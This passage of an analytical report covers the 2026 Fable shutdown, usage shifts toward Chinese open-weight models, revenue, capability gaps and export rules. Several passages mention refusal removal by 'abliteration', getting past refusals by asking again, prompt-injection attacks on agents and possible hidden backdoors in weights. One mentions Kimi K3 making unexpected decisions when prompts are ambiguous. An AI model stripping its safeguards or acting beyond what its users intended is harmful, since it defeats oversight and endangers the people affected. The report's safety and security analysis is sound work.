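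### Separating the shutdown from GLM-5.2

*Quantitative Analysis* argues that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. It reports that GLM's share rose from zero in the first half of June to 6.7% in the last week, but its own daily counts contradict the zero. The older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That is 0.44 trillion a week, or 1.8% of the 24 trillion tokens processed in the first week.

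The weekly shares seem to include only GLM-5.2, the new model, which handled about 300 billion tokens a day in the last week, or 6.6% of the total. With both GLM models included, GLM's share rose from 1.8% to about 7.2%, a gain of 5.4 points. Even if all the share Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, it would explain only 28% to 57% of that gain, depending on the baseline.

The daily counts also help to separate the shutdown from GLM-5.2's release, because they were a few days apart. Fable went offline on the evening of Friday 12 June. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, opened GLM-5.2 to its own subscribers the next day, but the model reached OpenRouter only on Tuesday 16 June. GLM-5.1 handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, less than before the shutdown. Weekend traffic is normally low, but Monday's was also below the earlier average. GLM's traffic then rose to 262 billion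 tokens on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday.

Developers who lost Fable therefore did not rush to the existing GLM model. The surge began with the new release, and some of it probably came from automatic settings, since the old GLM-5.1 handled more than half of Wednesday's tokens.

GLM-5.2 would have come out even without the shutdown. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that no company had built its June models in response to the order, and that two of them, from Cohere and Moonshot AI, came out on or before the day of the shutdown. Z.ai did use the shutdown in its marketing. It timed the launch of GLM-5.2 to 5:21 p.m., the same time Anthropic had received the government's letter the day before. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that his model was open, as Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a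 chance to shine*.

OhmyNews reports that use of GLM-5.2 was still growing by about 30% a week in early July, after Fable came back, and so was use of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which had nothing to do with the episode. If the shutdown had been the main reason for GLM's growth, that growth should have stalled by then.

The shift to Chinese models was well under way by June. They took a lasting lead on OpenRouter around 19 March, according to Journal du Net. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models in the week of the shutdown all came from Chinese companies. Price is the most likely cause. An OpenRouter employee cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less.

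Market growth also makes shares harder to interpret. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that weekly traffic rose from 24 to 32 trillion tokens during June. If Anthropic had kept every customer and its traffic had stayed at 4.6 trillion, its share would still have fallen from 19.1% to 14.4% because all the new traffic went to other companies.

### Usage after Fable came back

The developers Hua studied only partly returned to Fable. In the first two weeks of July, 26.9% of their labelled pull requests named it. That figure is too low, because another third named no model, most of them from one developer. Among those that named a model, about 41% named Fable. June's 82.3% was unusually high, since Hua had chosen people who tried Fable at once. The restored model also had a stricter filter and, for subscribers, a usage limit. Anthropic had released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, the day before Fable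 returned.

Spending data suggest that Fable stayed a minority choice. Ramp, an American corporate card company, tracks what about 70,000 customers spend on AI. Fable 5 received 8.0% of their spending on Anthropic in July, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8, according to Willison (2026). Opus 5, a cheaper model released on 24 July, overtook Fable within about a month.

On OpenRouter, Chinese models kept their lead through the autumn. In the week of 7 September, they processed 61.2 trillion of the platform's 127 trillion tokens, while American models processed 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global counted that as their 30th consecutive week in the lead, which puts the start in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks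 before Fable went offline.

These national totals probably cover only the models on OpenRouter's weekly leaderboard. In the week of 5 October, the Chinese total rose by 51% while the whole platform grew by less than 4%, according to Global Times. Such a large shift in customer demand would be very unusual in one week, but more Chinese models entering the leaderboard would easily explain the increase.

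Use of Anthropic's models on the platform may well have grown even as their share shrank. In the same October week, Claude Opus 5.5 alone handled 5.02 trillion tokens, close to the 5.63 trillion that all of Anthropic's models handled in a week at the end of June. Because the platform's total had grown so much, that was only 2.9% of it.

### Anthropic's revenue and customers

OpenRouter accounts for a very small part of Anthropic's business. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July at $140 million. If all of that came from its 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through it. OhmyNews reports that just over half of spending on the platform went to Anthropic, which would be about $1.3 billion. That is 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, so even a large loss on OpenRouter would barely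 reduce the company's total revenue.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second, which included the first 18 days of the shutdown. The company had told investors to expect $10.9 billion for that quarter, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its annualised revenue (a short period's sales scaled up to a year) rose from about $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

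The shutdown probably did some damage. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a Financial Times story reproduced on the Link mailing list, reports that revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's decision, and then recovered.

A rough calculation shows why the quarter could still beat its forecast. Suppose customers would have put 8% of their spending into Fable in June, as Ramp's customers did in July. Dataconomy (2026) reported an expected run rate of more than $50 billion by the end of June, or about $4.2 billion a month, so 18 days of Fable would have brought in about $200 million. If customers did the same work with Opus at half the price, Anthropic lost about $100 million, less than 1% of the quarter's revenue. The true loss could be larger, because Anthropic had planned to offer Fable to subscribers without July's cap and expected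 very high demand.

Growth slowed much more after Fable had returned. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, after growing 144% in the second. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the annual rate Anthropic had reached at the end of July, so most of the slowdown seems to have come in August and September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames Fable's data-retention rule, models that people disliked, stronger competition and perhaps the season, but does not mention the shutdown.

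Ramp's data suggest that price also played a part. The average price its customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45%, and some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

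The share of American businesses paying Anthropic also kept rising. In Ramp's index, it was 34.4% in April, according to VentureBeat (2026). It then rose from 42.4% in June to 43.5% in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. July's smaller gain may be a delayed effect of the shutdown, but GPT-5.6 also went on general sale that month. The index leaves out foreign companies, which had the most reason to worry about an order aimed at foreign nationals.

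Anthropic's customer count is less useful here. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A company that spent $200,000 in the spring and left in June would still be counted. Revenue is better evidence because most customers pay for what they use and stop paying almost immediately when they stop using Claude.

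### What companies did in practice

Published accounts of individual companies are anecdotes, and most are about cost. OhmyNews reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and halved its AI bill. The savings would have justified the switch whether or not Fable was available.

After the shutdown, Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told AFP that losing Fable made him realise "it's almost like a drug". He called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. AFP's story, carried by Dawn, does not report that he switched.

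The New Stack describes open-weight models as companies' "instant second source" but names no company that used one that way. Its stronger point is that Claude Code and rival programming tools can work with models from several makers, so a team can often switch models by changing the address its software sends requests to. It suggests that a bank could run a small Cohere model on its own machines for confidential code and buy GLM-5.2 for bulk work. The bank would still have to test both models on its own tasks in advance, which is most of the work of keeping a second supplier ready.

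Usage data mostly doesn't show how companies prepared for another shutdown. A company that signs a contract with a backup supplier and sends it a few test requests hardly changes anyone's token share, so more companies may have prepared than the June figures reflect. Poe Zhao, quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send some of their work to GLM-5.2 and keep using their other models.

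Foreign governments also began to look for alternatives. Gordon reported on 16 June that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Ten days later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A second American supplier protects a customer against one company's decisions or breakdowns, but not against restrictions from the US government.

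The shutdown is weak evidence of how customers behave when they lose a model they depend on, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the research firm Forrester expected Anthropic's direct losses to be small for the same reason. A company that had built its products around a model for a year would find it harder to leave, but would also have a stronger reason to protect itself against another shutdown.

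### Can withholding a model increase demand?

Restricting a model could make it more attractive if customers take the restriction as a sign of quality or fear that competitors will get it first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos in the spring. Anthropic's ordinary sales also grew very quickly while it held Mythos back, and its share of businesses in Ramp's index rose by eight points between April and June. But that share had already quadrupled in the year to April, and most of these customers could buy Opus and Claude Code but not Mythos. The publicity around Mythos may have helped, but these figures don't show how much of the growth came from it rather than from the products on sale.

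Fable's return is a better test, because by then customers could buy the publicized model. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, Anthropic's post about the government order had drawn more attention than the launch, and its statement on X got 13.3 million views. The Hacker News post announcing Fable's return got 60 points and 12 comments. In July, Fable accounted for 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic. Weeks of publicity did not outweigh a price twice that of Opus, the filters and the data storage rules. One lawyer, writing for Steptoe, found that the restored Fable seemed "even touchier than before".

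High demand for Anthropic's Red Team Access has pushed reviews past the two-week target, which is evidence that people want the less restricted model. The delay doesn't show much about whether scarcity itself increases demand, because security testers need a model that doesn't refuse their work and would want it just as much if anyone could have it. Anthropic has not published the number of applicants, so a slow review team could explain part of the wait.

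GPT-5.6 did well after its 13-day preview. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion, and the Financial Times credits the launch. But nearly all of that growth came after OpenAI put the model on general sale. The model was also cheap for its quality, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, a little over half Fable's prices. Still, the preview doesn't seem to have put customers off.

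GPT-5.6 also made it harder for Anthropic to ration Fable. Anthropic repeatedly postponed removing Fable from subscriptions, most recently to 19 July (Willison, 2026). It then announced that Fable would stay in its Max and Team Premium plans, at half the usage limit. Willison, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), attributes the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6, and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

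## Can open-weight models replace the models that are withheld?

Customers who can't get a withheld model can download one of the best open-weight models instead, and nobody can switch off their copy. These models can now do much of the programming and office work that closed models could do about four months earlier. They are further behind in hacking, the ability that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict most tightly. The supply of new open weights is less certain than it was in the summer. In November Alibaba kept its newest flagship model closed, while Beijing was consulting on export controls for large models.

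### What each developer publishes

Chinese developers have mostly published the weights of their flagship models, while the big American labs publish those of smaller ones. RedMonk, which tracks 96 models, found in September that Chinese developers typically publish the weights within 10 to 14 days. American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish them at all. In the table, MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences with few conditions, while a custom licence can restrict commercial use.

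| Developer | Published weights compared with its best model | How soon | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its leading models, including R1 and V4 Pro | Same day for R1 in January 2025 | Permissive for R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, its flagship in July 2026 | 11 days promised for K3 | Custom for K3, stricter than for K2 |
| Z.ai | Its flagships, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Three days after subscribers got GLM-5.2 | MIT for GLM-5.2 |
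| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 in large and small versions, but not the newer Qwen4-Max | Smaller Qwen4 models promised "soon" | Apache 2.0 for a small Qwen 3.8, commercial restrictions on the largest |
| Nvidia | Nemotron, its main family | Same day for the smallest Nemotron 3 in December 2025 | OpenMDW, written for AI models, on 19 of its models |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, its largest model in December 2025, though it keeps some others closed | Same day | Apache 2.0 |
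| OpenAI | gpt-oss, weaker than its closed models | Two days before GPT-5 in August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemma, small models distilled from Gemini | On a separate schedule from Gemini | Google's own terms up to Gemma 3, Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 |

These licences may be weaker than they look. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, and that if it doesn't, a licence based on copyright may not bind anyone. Moonshot's custom licence does let other companies run K3 on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed.

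Alibaba's policy change matters most, because Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights and costs $1.50 per million input tokens. That is half of Kimi K3's launch price, so customers can still get the model cheaply, but they can't keep a copy or move to another host if Alibaba raises the price or withdraws it.

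Alibaba may have had several reasons not to give away its new flagship model. It says the model beats Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A company has less reason to give away a model it can sell. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect the decision to worries about hacking and the proposed export rules.

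Meta has moved partly in the other direction. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller version of its closed model Muse Spark, with an Apache licence and weights "coming soon". It announced a newer version of Glimmer before publishing the weights of the first.

### The gap in months and in points

The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. That gap is 8 points on its index, which combines many tests of ability, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at around three months.

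A lag in months can mislead because it doesn't measure how far an open model scores below the best closed one. Researchers usually take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that score. But Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60, so a customer comparing the two would have seen a nine-point difference.

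Kimi K3 narrowed that difference in July with a score of 57, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. RedMonk notes that K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the fixing of real software faults, but only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests practical work with agents.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that answers to public tests get into training data, which raises scores without making models better at new problems.

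The American testing centre CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. The scores below are percentages from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI switched off the closed models' filters for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
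| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

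GLM-5.2 scored within about four points of every closed model on the science questions. It scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on the private programming test and less than 40% as high on ExploitBench. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

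The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it was shrinking. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Later open models are better at hacking but have not caught up. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, after testers gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 on exploits but was still far behind the leading American models. As of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking and puts it 6 to 7 months behind closed models. GLM-5.3 was released in August,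 so it matched the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

### When a weaker model is more useful

Someone without approval for Mythos gets a filtered model, so closed models' unfiltered scores can mislead them. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against the versions the public can buy. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit. A penetration tester without Anthropic's Red Team Access may get more from a model with half of Opus 4.8's skill than from one whose filter stops the job at the first prompt.

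Hugging Face's staff were in this position when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and they used GLM-5.2 to defend the company instead.

Biologists may benefit in a similar way. Fable still routes virology and toxicology questions to another model, while GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 8.5 points below Mythos Preview on FrontierScience, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, so a professional would have to check its answers carefully.

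The case for switching is stronger for ordinary programming. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They add that hardly anyone used DeepSeek R1, the celebrated open model of early 2025, for paid work.

### The cost of a completed task

Customers care less about the price per token than about the cost of a finished job. Taboga reports the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on each model in the summer of 2026, along with each model's output speed.

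| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Cost of the whole index | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 / $6 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 is cheaper than the three closed models most like it, but not by nearly as much as DeepSeek R1 was in 2025. K3 generated about 130 million tokens to finish the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. It was also the slowest of the six models, taking about five minutes to produce a 10,000-token answer, compared with a little over two minutes for Fable 5 and one for GLM-5.2.

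The cheapest model in the table, xAI's Grok 4.5, is closed, so a low price doesn't depend on open weights. Closed prices have also fallen since, with Fable 5.2 costing 20% less per token than Fable 5. If Fable 5.2 used the same number of tokens, the tests would cost about $4,500, and K3's saving would shrink from 57% to 46%.

The index costs include wrong answers. AISI instead compared pairs of models using only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so a customer who uses another host may pay more or less.

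A task that the open model fails at costs extra, because somebody has to do it again. Suppose a company sends every task to GLM-5.2 first and passes the failures to Opus 4.6, which always succeeds. At AISI's prices, the average cost per task is:

$6.12 + (share of failures × $15.17)

Trying GLM-5.2 first costs less than $15.17 on average if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. But someone also has to notice each failure. If that takes a hypothetical $20 of an employee's time, GLM-5.2 has to succeed about 74% of the time to be worth trying first. The cheap model is therefore a good choice for work that a program can check automatically, such as code with a full set of tests, but a poor choice where mistakes are hard to spot.

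### What the weights don't include

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a company would need 35 of them just to load the model, which would cost $875,000 at the early-2025 price of $25,000 a chip. That excludes the servers, the electricity and the memory for users' requests. For this reason, RedMonk considers K3 impractical to run locally. American open models such as gpt-oss and Gemma are much smaller and run on ordinary hardware, but they are much weaker.

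Within days of launching K3 on 16 July, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. The weights, which it had promised to publish by 27 July, were not yet public, so for about a week no other host could take the overflow. Even a delay of 10 to 14 days covers the period when demand for a new model is highest.

A company that does have the hardware still needs the software around the model. That includes search systems, as Taboga points out, because a downloaded model has no information from after its training ended. Without search, it can't quote today's price or a law that changed last week.

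Improving a model takes practice tasks, scoring methods and experienced staff as well as the weights. A company with only the weights can use the model as it is but can't change it much. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google owe their lead less to the weights than to the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its mistakes. Nvidia and Hugging Face publish free tools for this work, though IDC concedes that the tools do not yet fit together into something most companies could adopt.

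Most customers avoid many of these problems by buying the model from a hosting company.

### Worries about Chinese models

Customers that run the weights on their own machines avoid the risk that Chinese law will force the developer to hand over their data. If they use an American host, they have to trust that host instead of the developer.

Closed American models carry a different risk for foreign customers, who learned in June that their access could be cut off. At the G7 summit, President Macron warned of a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

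Running a model on the customer's own servers does not remove flaws in its behavior. Taboga mentions censorship in Chinese models and Moonshot's admission that K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions when a prompt is ambiguous. An agent with access to company files would still have that fault. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or document to take over an agent that reads it. CAISI tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model resisted attacks that CAISI designed for it longer than other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so Z.ai's online service may behave differently.

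In theory, someone could train a hidden weakness into a model that customers would then download. CAISI's tests might not find it. A bank that wants to be sure it is protected has to limit what the model can access, which is sensible with any supplier.

Legal risks depend partly on where the model runs. An American engineering firm that pastes export-controlled drawings into DeepSeek's own service may be exporting them to China. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, it sends nothing abroad. But National Law Review warns that any company with exposure to American export controls can violate them through the way it works with a Chinese model, so self-hosting may not remove the risk.

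Government bans on Chinese AI can apply even to models that could be run safely. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech government made a similar rule for its administration that July. A US bill to bar federal agencies from using AI from hostile countries had not passed by August 2026. A company that sells to governments may therefore avoid Chinese models for commercial reasons.

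### The safety argument against open release

AISI argues against publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking, first because the developer permanently loses control of it. Users can also remove the model's refusals, the one safeguard that comes with the weights. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds the part of a model's internal calculations responsible for refusing and removes it. Even without tampering, refusals are often weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again.

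In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's fixes become public before users receive them, so an attacker can work out the flaw from a fix and attack people who are not yet protected.

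Zhang adds that attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. He quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who says current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them if it misjudged the model's safety.

Defenders of openness reply that an open model should be judged by the harm it adds to what people can already do. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model of the time on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. But DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models that scored about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit access to this knowledge. The weakness of this argument is that every developer can make it once one rival has published a comparable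 model.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of harm that cheaper measures can't prevent. Such measures include software companies fixing flaws and suppliers of dangerous materials checking their customers. It also argues that keeping open models behind the frontier makes everyone depend on a few companies, a point strengthened by the shutdown of Fable. But the article assumed in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage, and evidence has since contradicted that assumption for hacking.

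Another reply is that open models help defenders as much as attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

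Papadatos has the stronger case where repairs are slow. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. That gap is now about half a year, and the slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest that many open-source maintainers would need longer.

This argument applies to a few highly capable models, so it does not justify closing the rest. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding model by model and openly releasing those whose developers can show that the risks are manageable. Some Chinese developers have begun doing something similar. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws before it published the weights in August. Tencent removed some of Hy4's hacking abilities before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that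 leaving attack material out of training is a good balance of cost and effect, "but it's not perfect".

### The July letter and Washington

Less than a week after K3's launch, senior White House officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. On Friday 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to separate legitimate distillation from theft. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the following week.

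Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reported that on Monday 27 July Anthropic was the only major American laboratory that had not signed the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the whole industry "save for Anthropic" had come out in favour of open-source AI. Constantin argued that Anthropic had itself made the letter's case six weeks earlier, when the government took Fable offline.

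The comparison is only partly fair. Anthropic accepts that officials may block unsafe releases, and it could bring Fable back with a new filter only because it controlled the weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting cheap competitors, and many signatories have the opposite interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft sells access to them.

OpenAI's signature may not mean much. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, while the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds.

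A targeted ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using a model and hosting companies from selling it. It would do little to stop criminals or foreign users, who could download the file elsewhere. It would therefore protect American laboratories from competition more reliably than it would protect hospitals from hackers. Nobody has yet tested how such a ban would apply to a model that an American company had already downloaded and adapted.

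### Beijing's export rules

The Chinese government has gone further than the American one. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of any model that meets one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations
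- at least 2 trillion weights
- a place in the world's top 10 for performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, among other measures

No Chinese model had reached the first limit by October. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of that limit. Kimi K3, Qwen4-Max and the largest Qwen 3.8 models exceed the second limit. DeepSeek's models are smaller, but V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter that month, so it could meet the third test.

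The draft would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through an API, website or app, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains. A company that runs GLM-5.2 can therefore keep running it. The uncertainty is about future models, and it affects Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

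Exporters already have to register while the government considers the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, so Beijing still allows both. ChinaTalk expects the draft to encourage laboratories to publish large models before the rules are final, or to keep later models just under 2 trillion weights.

The rules on hacking tools may matter more to customers seeking a substitute for Mythos. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and would require a licence for some tools that find software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). If Chinese developers comply by weakening their models' hacking skills, as Tencent and Moonshot did in November, penetration testers will have a less useful alternative. The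 consultation closed on 15 November, and the rules were still a proposal in early December.
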